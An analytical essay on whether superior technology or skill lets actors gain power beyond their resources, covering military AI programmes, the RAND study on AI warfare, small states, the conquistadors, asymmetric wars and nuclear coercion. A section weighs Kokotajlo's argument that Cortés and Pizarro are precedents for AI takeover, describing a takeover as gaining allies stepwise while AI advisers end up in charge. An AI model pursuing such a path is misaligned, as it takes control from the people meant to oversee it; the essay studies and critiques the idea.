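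Sensors that could find a tank at night were little help in finding insurgents who planted bombs and then went home. Violence in Iraq fell sharply after 2007, when the United States sent about 30,000 more troops, moved them into neighbourhoods and paid Sunni tribesmen who had turned against al-Qaeda. The improvement depended on local politics and did not last. In 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from Iraqi forces that the United States had trained.

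In 2001, American special forces and bombers helped Afghan allies drive the Taliban from power within about two months. The United States then spent more than $80 billion on a new Afghan army and police, with around 300,000 members on paper. That army depended on American air support and foreign mechanics. After it lost both in 2021, the Taliban took nearly every provincial capital, and then Kabul, in ten days.

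Rivals had been studying the American methods since 1991. In 1993 China's leaders told their armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. Over the next two decades China built its own navigation satellites and developed missiles to hit airfields and aircraft carriers. Russia and Iran also acquired accurate missiles and drones.

As a more recent example of superior technology, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel. Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 incoming weapons, though Iran had signalled the attack days ahead. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* (2026) quotes the analyst Benjamin Jensen on Iran's later use of $100,000 drones to destroy radars worth millions.

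### Autonomy and AI

In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what officials called the third offset strategy. China and Russia could now threaten the bases and ships from which American forces would fight, so the United States needed a new advantage. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, looked for it in AI, autonomous machines, and teams of people and machines.

The Pentagon opened an office near Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from technology companies. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The Trump administration dropped the "third offset" label but kept much of the work.

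The Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023, aimed to counter China's numerical advantage by fielding thousands of autonomous drones, cheap enough to lose, within two years. According to press reports, it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) then absorbed the initiative. Task & Purpose reports that the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for the group in fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million. This 240-fold increase overstates the growth in spending because the new request also consolidates funding for unmanned systems from across the department.

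On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to start work by 1 October 2027, and an interim effort called Project Agincourt. UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* reports that, two weeks later, an official said DAWG would move into a new task force under Special Operations Command. Congress had not approved the new command or the money for it.

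According to Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the command would have its own people, budget, buying powers and career paths. Career paths matter because officers may avoid a speciality that leads to no promotion. Under Horowitz's theory, this kind of change is necessary for using an innovation well. Ryan also notes that a drone can be out of date before the government has finished buying it.

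Deliveries of drones and drone defenses have grown. According to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), Central Command, which covers the Middle East, received more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026. About 95% of these items were defensive, which suggests how far rivals had caught up in cheap drones. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Picks 25 Vendors for Drone Dominance Phase I* (2026) describes a separate plan to buy more than 200,000 attack drones by 2027 for $1 billion, or at most $5,000 each on average.

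AI software has reached combat faster than the drones. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war on Iran. According to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in that war and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. The number of targets struck measures effort, not whether the war achieved its political aims.

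The Pentagon does not own these models, and it has tried to limit its suppliers' control over them. Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth required all military AI contracts to allow any lawful use, a month before the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Other obstacles lie inside the armed forces. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's plans for AI and the technology's widespread use.

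### Where better cognition helps, and where information runs out

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), published by RAND in January 2026, examines how AI might change the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber attack and cyber defence. Burdette and six co-authors call their assessment preliminary. It rests on reasoning, models and history, since no two armies with advanced AI have fought each other.

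Their argument about quantity threatens the logic of the earlier offsets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* (2026) gives the example of 300 excellent autonomous fighters against 950 cheap drones, where each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

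Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win with about 300 left. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. So three times the numbers cancels nine times the quality, and the RAND researchers think a 9-to-1 advantage in quality is about the best that one advanced military could achieve against another.

Cost makes this worse for the side with better aircraft. By the study's estimate, a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. The price of 300 J-20s would buy about 1,400 robotic fighters, and each J-20 would need to be 4.7², or about 22, times as lethal as a robotic fighter for the two forces to be evenly matched.

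The square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every enemy. If the fighters can stay hidden and pick off drones one at a time, each side's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. The fighters then have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950 for the drones and win easily. Better aircraft can still beat more numerous ones, but only if they can find the enemy while staying hidden.

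AI would help armies find targets, because it can combine satellite images, radar and radio signals faster than any staff of analysts. It would also help them hide. The RAND researchers describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. Suppose an army hides 100 tanks among 900 decoys. If the enemy's AI classifies 90% of both correctly, it identifies 90 tanks and mistakes 90 decoys for tanks, so the enemy needs only 180 missiles to attack 90 tanks. If the decoys look identical to tanks on every sensor the enemy is using, attacking 90 tanks takes about 900 missiles on average, and a better AI wouldn't reduce that number without a different sensor or a closer look.

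The researchers add a mathematical reason for doubt. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This is a weaker objection than their point about missing information, which is harder to get around, because computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems such as planning delivery routes.

The same limit leads the researchers to favour mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, much as junior officers did under AirLand Battle. They do not expect AI to give the advantage to either a single brilliant headquarters or swarms that decide for themselves, because forward units and headquarters will still each know things that the other does not.

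A 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada suggests how much AI can improve planning when the information is already available. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* (2026) reports that an AI system produced plans in less than a minute, and 97% of them were workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. But the vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, and one operator called the results an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

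In a war, no vendor would have prepared the data, and the enemy would be trying to corrupt it. Pfaff (2026) likewise argues in *Fighting with Data* that an advantage in decision-making will depend less on processing more information than on understanding it when much is uncertain.

Cyber defence is one field where the defender already holds most of the information. An attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, all of which the defender has to protect. The RAND researchers expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run if AI can remove most flaws before anyone installs the software. Attackers would still get in sometimes, and an AI system that guards a network would become a target.

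RAND warns against spending as if the United States will have an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage". Its researchers want planners to assume a capable opponent who adapts and also uses AI, whereas Aschenbrenner imagines an opponent without superintelligence. After the Gulf War, China needed about two decades to build precise weapons that could threaten American bases and ships. If rivals take that long to copy military AI, Aschenbrenner's picture is the more useful guide. Iran's cheap drones suggest that rivals may copy some of it much sooner.

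## States and small groups that gained power beyond their resources

Small states that competed successfully with much larger ones are a better test of what skill can do for an actor with few resources than the US victory in the Gulf War. The United States had a far larger economy than Iraq as well as better technology. Venice, the Dutch Republic, Singapore and Israel all faced rivals with at least seven times as many people.

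| State and date | Population | Larger rival | Rival's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, about 1550 | 2 million, with its territories | Ottoman Empire | 15 million or more |
| Dutch Republic, 1672 | 1.9 million | France | 20 million |
| Singapore, 1965 | 1.9 million | Indonesia | 100 million |
| Israel, 1967 | 2.7 million | Egypt, Syria and Jordan | 40 million |

### Venice

Venice grew up on islands in a lagoon with almost no farmland, and its people lived by carrying goods between western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. In the early twelfth century the government opened its own shipyard, the Arsenal, which eventually built most of the war fleet and kept spare hulls ready to equip. Two centuries later the state began to organise yearly merchant convoys. Private merchants hired the galleys, which sailed under a captain appointed by the Senate.

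The Arsenal helped Venice survive heavy defeats. In 1298 its rival Genoa captured or destroyed 83 of the 95 galleys in a Venetian fleet. Venice equipped another 100 galleys and got tolerable peace terms.

Merchants needed money as well as ships. Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* describes the colleganza, a contract that allowed people without capital to trade abroad. In its usual form, an investor supplied the money and a travelling merchant took the goods overseas in return for a quarter of the profit. If a voyage turned 100 ducats into 140, the investor got 130 and the traveller 10. If the ship sank, the investor bore the loss.

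Venice gained influence because other states needed its ships. In 1082 the Byzantine emperor exempted Venetian merchants from customs duties in return for naval help against the Normans. In 1204 Venice and an army of crusaders who could not pay for their passage captured Constantinople, and Venice acquired ports and islands along the route east.

Venice also benefited from luck, its location and divisions among its enemies. Puga and Trefler attribute its independence to fortunate events in the ninth century, and its trade partly to its location between two regions that were growing richer. Byzantium had also regained control of the eastern sea lanes in the 960s. In 1509 France, Spain, the Pope and the Holy Roman Emperor combined against Venice, which lost nearly all its mainland territory within weeks. It recovered most of the land over the next few years, largely because its enemies fell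 out.

The Ottomans showed that a larger state could build ships as the Arsenal did. In 1571 Venice, Spain and the Pope destroyed most of the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto. The Ottomans built about 150 galleys over the following winter, and in 1573 Venice gave up Cyprus in exchange for peace.

Venice's institutions had also become less open. From 1297 the richest merchants turned seats in the Great Council, the city's parliament, into hereditary positions, and they later barred outsiders from the most profitable trade. Using records of 8,178 council members and 6,959 noble marriages, Puga and Trefler found that families that were powerful before 1297 later dominated the galley convoys.

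### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch provinces that rebelled against Spain in the late sixteenth century faced a monarchy that ruled much of Europe and drew silver from the Americas. Their advantage was cheap credit. Holland, the richest province, paid about 8% interest on its loans around 1600 and about 4% by 1655. A tax that brings in 1 million guilders a year can cover the interest on 12.5 million at 8%, or 25 million at 4%. Lenders trusted Holland because it set aside particular taxes to pay them, and because many of the men who ran its cities had lent it money themselves. The Spanish crown stopped paying its creditors in 1575, 1596, 1607, 1627 and 1647.

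Credit improved the army mainly by letting the Dutch pay their soldiers on time. Spanish troops in the Low Countries mutinied more than 40 times between 1572 and 1607, usually over wages. Money also gave the Dutch influence abroad. Their merchants depended on the strait beside Copenhagen for their trade in Baltic grain, so when Sweden besieged the city in 1658, the Dutch sent a fleet that broke through to it.

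Rivers protected Holland, as did low-lying fields that could be flooded. Spain was also fighting France and the Ottomans, and England sent troops to the Dutch rebels in 1585. That year Spain recaptured Antwerp, the region's leading port, and many of the city's merchants moved north with their money and contacts.

In 1672 France, England and two small German states attacked the Dutch Republic, and French troops occupied three of its seven provinces within weeks. The Dutch flooded the land in front of Holland, kept the English fleet off the coast, and found allies in Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor. They survived, but fought France alongside their allies for much of the next four decades. By 1713 interest on debt took well over half of Holland's ordinary revenue, and the Republic was no longer a great power.

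### Singapore

When Malaysia expelled Singapore in 1965, the new state had 580 square kilometres of land, no oil, too little fresh water, and an income per head of about $500. Its income per head is now more than $80,000. The usual explanation is good administration. The government paid officials well and punished corruption, used a single agency to attract foreign manufacturers, and moved most of the population into public housing.

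Singapore also had an excellent location beside the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping routes. It had been a free port since 1819, and Britain kept forces there until 1971. Jamaica, also an island and former British colony with a good harbour, is a rough comparison. Its income per head was about the same as Singapore's in the mid-1960s and is now less than a tenth of it. Administration probably does not explain the whole gap, because Jamaica was much further from the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

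Singapore's reputation for competence has brought it some influence, mostly as a host and organiser. In 1992 it founded the Forum of Small States, which now has more than 100 members, at the United Nations. In 2018 it hosted the first summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un.

Singapore has little power to compel larger states. In November 2016, when Beijing was annoyed by Singapore's position on the South China Sea, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan. Singapore protested and got them back two months later.

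### Israel

Israel fought major wars in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, mainly against Egypt, Jordan and Syria. Its best-known advantages are training and how quickly it calls up reservists. In 1967 it mobilised about 260,000 soldiers, nearly one in ten of its people. That roughly matched the number of troops its neighbours had deployed against it, even though they had 15 times its population.

Training let Israel do more with its aircraft. Ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in under ten minutes, so each jet could fly several missions in a morning. On 5 June 1967 Israeli pilots destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in about three hours. Without air cover, the Egyptian army in Sinai collapsed, and within six days Israel had taken Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

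Other conditions also favoured Israel. France had sold it its best jets, tens of thousands of Egyptian troops were away fighting in Yemen, and the Arab armies coordinated badly. After the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, the United States flew in weapons during the fighting, and it has since become Israel's main military supplier. Effort mattered as well as skill. Abu-Qarn (2008), in *Six decades of the Israeli-Arab conflict*, notes that both sides devoted an unparalleled share of their resources to their armed forces.

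Military success gave Israel something to bargain with. In 1979 Egypt signed a peace treaty in exchange for Sinai, and the United States gave both countries large amounts of aid. Israel has found it much harder to get its way with armed groups and occupied populations. The Noahpinion blog post *Western democracies are actually pretty good at war* counts Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon among the recent failures of democratic armies. Israel did Hezbollah far more damage in 2024 and killed its leader, so the 2006 war did not show the most Israel could achieve. But Israel has controlled the West Bank since 1967 without persuading Palestinians to accept its terms, and in October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

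### Poor in bulk, rich in surplus

Beckley's distinction between gross and net resources makes some of these successes less surprising. In 1967, Israel's GDP was roughly $4 billion and Egypt's roughly $5.5 billion at market exchange rates, but GDP per person was about $1,500 in Israel and about $170 in Egypt. Multiplying GDP by GDP per person, as Beckley does to estimate net resources, puts Israel ahead by about 6 to 1.

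The result fits Beckley's study of battles, which found that income per head was the best single predictor of the winner, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010). Israel may therefore owe much of its training to its wealth.

Net resources explain less about the Dutch. By Angus Maddison's estimates for 1700, France produced nearly five times as much as the Dutch Republic, but the Dutch produced more than twice as much per head. Beckley's proxy therefore still puts France ahead by about 2 to 1. Their surplus helps explain how the Dutch could resist France at all, but they also needed water defences, credit and allies.

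The objection also does not explain where the surplus came from. Singapore was poor in 1965 and became rich under the administration that people credit for its success, so its skill produced the income that later gave it strength. Venetian convoys and Dutch bonds likewise helped create the wealth that later paid for fleets. Israel's case is more mixed, because it received educated immigrants, money from Jews abroad, and reparations from West Germany. Beckley's argument therefore refutes the claim that skill let poor states beat rich ones, but skill may still have made some small states rich.

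### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are harder to explain by wealth, because small private expeditions carried them out. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, offered them as precedents for an AI takeover. He was answering the argument that an AI system would start with few resources and so would need almost godlike abilities to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He included a third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The figures in the table are Kokotajlo's.

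| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at landing; about 1,000 in the final assault | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | An empire of several million | A much larger empire | Several richer and more populous states |
| Local support | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Local allies, important to his success |
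| Disease | Smallpox, during the war | Epidemic before and during the invasion | No part |
| Political division | Many cities resented Aztec rule | Civil war | Local conflicts |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage, and ruled through him. Meanwhile a Spanish governor sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the capital, and he lost many of his men. He took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and returned with them and other allies the next year.

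Pizarro copied the tactic of taking the ruler hostage. He invited the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, killed his attendants, and captured him. He used Atahualpa to give orders for several months, then killed him and governed through other Incas.

Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain these results. He thinks 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would not have conquered Mexico. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he adds that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He prefers an explanation that combines technology with cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese had acquired from earlier conquests.

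Kokotajlo therefore describes a takeover as a diplomatic process. The newcomer persuades people to obey it, wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next battle, so it never has to fight everyone at once. For AI, he suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, and the advisers then turn out to be in charge.

### Allies, disease and division

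Indigenous warriors did most of the fighting in Cortés's attack on Tenochtitlan. His army had 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so about 99% of it was indigenous. Kokotajlo estimates that there were 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two armies may have been about the same size. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting, and may have seen the alliance as a way to use well-armed foreigners against an old enemy.

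Unusually, the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies. They did this partly through cunning, breaking treaties they had signed. They also received reinforcements from across the Atlantic, while epidemics kept reducing the native population. Direct control came slowly. Commenters on the *Lessons on AI Takeover* talk pointed out that the Spaniards at first kept local rulers and existing systems of tribute. The conquest of Peru took about 40 years, partly because the Spaniards also fought one another.

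In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés landed, with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, although some readers of Kokotajlo's post thought disease had weakened the Aztecs before the landing. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard. But it also killed the new Aztec emperor within months of the Spaniards' expulsion and disrupted the government just as Cortés was gathering allies.

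Afonso's campaign is better evidence of skill because disease had no part in it, and his opponents sometimes had more cannon than he did. But he was trying to hold ports rather than rule empires, and Portuguese ships were better suited to fighting at sea than most of those they met. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals.

### The attempts that failed

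Lists of small states and groups that gained power usually leave out the ones that failed. Suppose 100 small states have excellent institutions and 100 have ordinary ones, and that six of the well-run states and two of the ordinary ones outlast much larger rivals. Historians who study only the eight survivors will find that three-quarters were well run. Good institutions tripled the chance of success in this example, but 94% of the states that had them still failed.

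Amalfi, in southern Italy, was trading with Constantinople when Venice was still a minor port. Unlike Venice, it had no lagoon to protect it, and the Normans took it in 1073. In the early 1990s, Armenian forces beat Azerbaijan, which had about twice as many people. A writer in 2000 might have listed Armenia with Israel as a small state with power beyond its resources. But Azerbaijan spent oil money on drones and other weapons, quickly defeated Armenia in 2020 (Noahpinion), and took the rest of the disputed territory in 2023.

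Kokotajlo denies that he picked only favourable cases. He points out that three men from the same small region conquered parts of three separate empires within about 30 years, and that he found Afonso by predicting from the other two that a third would exist. When asked about failures at his talk, he estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or other causes.

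Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. In 1539 he landed in Florida with similar weapons and about 600 men, more than three times as many as Pizarro had started with. Like Pizarro, he took chiefs hostage. But there was no single emperor whose capture would make millions of people obey, and the expedition failed. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico. His skill and equipment were at least comparable to Pizarro's, so their results differed mainly because of the societies they invaded.

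Seizing the centre of government could fail even in a kingdom. In 1596 about 120 Spanish soldiers sailed from Manila to Cambodia, where some of them raided the palace and killed the ruler. They helped put their own candidate on the throne, but in 1599 local opponents killed nearly all the Spaniards who remained.

### Prosperity, security and control

Skill has its clearest effect on prosperity. A small state can grow rich by trading with larger ones, as Singapore did without requiring Indonesia to give anything up. The larger states usually gain from the trade too, so they have little reason to stop it.

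Security is harder to maintain because an opponent is trying to take it away. Skill helped make the Dutch and the Israelis harder to attack, but the Dutch also needed allies and floodwater, and Israel needed foreign weapons. Neither could relax for long, and both spent heavily on their armed forces.

How much control a group gains over others depends most on who those others are. The Dutch East India Company, a private trader with its own soldiers and warships, used much the same skills across Asia in the seventeenth century, with very different results. In 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands, the world's main source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all of their roughly 15,000 inhabitants. In 1662 it lost its colony on Taiwan to the Chinese commander Koxinga, who had landed with about 25,000 men. The Japanese government confined the company's traders to a small artificial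 island in Nagasaki harbour, and they accepted this because the trade was profitable.

Kokotajlo's cases refute the claim that an actor must start out stronger than everyone else combined to take control, since Cortés started with 500 men and gathered an army as he went. The cases do not show that a modest advantage in cunning is usually enough, because Cortés and Pizarro found large numbers of people who wanted to overthrow their rulers, and de Soto did not. An AI system, or a company using one, might also find discontented people to recruit, but those people would have the advantage of knowing that the Tlaxcalans, who allied with Cortés, ended up under Spanish rule.

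## How opponents limit what superior resources can achieve

An outside power may fail despite far greater resources when most of the population unites against it, which did not happen in Mexico or Peru. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 men to fight a guerrilla movement there and lost. The United States later sent 500,000 to Vietnam and also withdrew. Andrew Mack tried to explain these failures in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975).

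### Unequal stakes

North Vietnam could not invade the United States, so the war was total for North Vietnam but limited for the United States. Mack argued that this difference decided the result. An American government fighting for national survival could have called on almost everything the country had, but the war in Vietnam had to compete for money and recruits with schools, welfare and every other public purpose. Even at the peak in 1968, American troops there made up only about a quarter of 1% of the U.S. population, and politics kept the government from sending more.

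In Mack's account, the stronger side loses gradually. The guerrillas survive by refusing to fight on the enemy's terms, and Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's point that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The outside power sends more troops, which brings more deaths, higher taxes and perhaps a draft. Citizens and soldiers who see no danger to their own country start to ask why they should accept this, and eventually the government can no longer continue the war.

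Winning battles may not preserve support for a war at home. The Americans killed large numbers of communist troops in the Tet offensive of 1968, but the shock at home led President Johnson not to seek another term. Washington also refused its generals' request for reinforcements for the first time. The French army crushed the rebels in the city of Algiers, partly by torture, and the torture helped turn opinion in France against the war. France gave up Algeria within about four years.

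Mack expected dictatorships to face similar pressure from within their elites, and used Portugal's wars in Africa as an example. In April 1974, after he had finished the article, Portuguese officers tired of those wars overthrew the government, and the colonies soon became independent. In *Great Powers, Small Wars*, Larisa Deriglazova examines British decolonisation and the American war in Iraq after 2003, and also concludes that economics and politics shaped events more than military capacity did.

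Mack's mechanism would probably be weaker for a state that fought mainly with machines, since it would lose fewer soldiers. But the state would still have to pay for the war and defend its conduct to its citizens.

### Matched and mismatched strategies

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) argues that Mack attributed too much to the gap in power. Strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899, when it saw the Cape as essential to protecting India. Mack's theory also cannot explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why weak states have won increasingly often.

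Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's armed forces by its population, halved the stronger side's total because it would have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it still led by at least 5 to 1. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, in millions, the calculation is:

(194 × 2.5 ÷ 2) ÷ (19 × 0.256) ≈ 50

This gave him about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them, as in his later study of 196 wars. He counted stalemates as losses for the stronger side.

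He then classified strategies as direct if they attacked the enemy's armed forces and indirect if they attacked its will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is an indirect defence. Indirect attacks include what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or putting them in camps. He predicted these results:

| | Weak side defends with a regular army | Weak side uses guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side attacks the enemy's forces** | Strong side wins | Weak side wins |
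| **Strong side attacks civilians or bombs to break their will** | Weak side wins | Strong side wins |

The stronger side won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7. Ivan Arreguín-Toft had expected this because delay gives opposition at home time to grow.

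In Vietnam, American troops destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in most of the large battles of 1965 and 1966. The North's leaders studied these defeats and put more of their effort into guerrilla war. American units kept searching for an enemy to destroy with artillery and aircraft, and the shelling and bombing killed villagers and lost the United States support. The United States could not easily change its approach because it had built its army to fight the Soviet Union in Europe. Regular North Vietnamese divisions took Saigon in 1975, two years after the American troops left.

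The theory explains fewer wars than its headline percentages suggest. Arreguín-Toft's figures imply that only about 22 of the 170 wars had opposite approaches, and that the weaker side won about 14 of those. The weaker side also won about 35 of the other wars, which the theory predicts it would lose. Strategy also cannot explain most of the rise in the weaker side's win rate, from roughly one in eight before 1850 to about half after 1950. The share of wars with opposite approaches rose from 6% to 22% between those periods, which would raise the win rate by only about six percentage points. Foreign support and the spread of nationalism probably matter too.

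His classification is also partly circular. He counted bombing as barbarism if a government accepted civilian deaths after its own assessments cast doubt on whether the campaign was working. Failing campaigns were therefore more likely to end up in the category he expected to fail. The study shows that a weaker opponent can greatly improve its chances by choosing a different kind of war, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

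### Deterrence and compellence

A stronger state would usually prefer to get its way through threats than by fighting. Deterrence uses a threat to stop an opponent from doing something, and compellence uses one to make it act or give something up. The economist Thomas Schelling, who named compellence, thought it was the harder of the two. A deterred government can claim it never meant to attack, but a compelled one has to retreat in public and may fear further demands.

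Deterrence is harder to verify because nobody can observe the attacks that a threat prevented. A state that has never been invaded may have deterred an invasion, or its neighbours may never have planned one.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly was a large enough technical lead to be a good test of both kinds of threat. It lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan, which surrendered within days. But the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the declaration mattered more.

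The monopoly did much less to change Soviet policy:

- **Eastern Europe.** In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, and the talks failed. Communist governments took control across the region, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948.
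- **Control of the bomb.** In 1946 the United States offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled all nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and continued with its own project.
- **Berlin.** In June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes to the western half of the city. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though these could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade 11 months later, after an airlift had shown that the city could survive it.

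The atomic monopoly's most likely success was in Iran, which Soviet troops left in May 1946. President Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one, and Iran had promised the Soviets an oil concession, which its parliament later rejected. The monopoly may also have helped deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe or on the aircraft supplying Berlin, but we can't be sure, because the Soviet Union was exhausted after the war and may not have wanted another.

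The threat was weak partly because the arsenal was small. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and using them might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe in response. Stalin also cared more about the countries on his border than Americans did, and few people expected an American president to destroy Soviet cities over the government of Poland.

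The American nuclear monopoly also gave Stalin a reason to build his own bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a special committee to do so, and spies gave the Soviets the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

### Do nuclear weapons make threats work?

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) looked for a wider pattern in 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

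| Who made the threat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% (10 of 49) |
| States without them | 32% |
| States with nuclear weapons facing a target without them | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated that threats by nuclear states succeeded 29% of the time and threats by other states 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nuclear weapons did not help the United States recover its diplomats from Iran in 1979. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory or rescuing hostages, and that using them would harm the challenger so much that targets doubt it would do so.

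Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, found in a 2013 study of 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of a later book, he estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the reasoning is that a state that would suffer more in a nuclear war has more reason to back down before one starts.

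The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Kroenig used a database of crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers who rescued hostages in the Congo. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither government had threatened the other. In a reply on Duck of Minerva, Kroenig defended the database as long-established and his result as robust. But Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and found that having weapons able to survive an attack mattered more than having more weapons. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

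Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is also limited, because most of the threats by nuclear states that it counts had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. About 30% worked, including those against Japan in 1945 and the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962. With ten cases, one different outcome would change the rate by ten percentage points.

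Downes and Glaser also think that both camps neglect selection. Suppose 100 states face a demand from a nuclear power, and 80 give in before any open threat. Only the 20 most determined states receive one. If five of them yield, open threats have a 25% success rate, even though the stronger state got its way 85% of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this and found no sign that it changed their results. Downes and Glaser answer that the test did not cover actual nuclear threats. They expect a nuclear advantage to help most when the threat is a surprise, because the target has not already taken it into account. A secret breakthrough in AI could produce such a surprise.

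In the continuing policy debate, the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) calls the case for nuclear superiority incoherent and the policies built on it dangerous. Most of this evidence suggests that nuclear states fail to compel others more often than they succeed, however much their advantage helps.

### Adaptation and balancing

Opponents can also reduce the value of a weapon by learning to counter it. When Ukraine first used American Excalibur shells, which steer by satellite, about 70% hit their targets. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that the figure fell to 6% within about six weeks, after Russia began jamming the signals.

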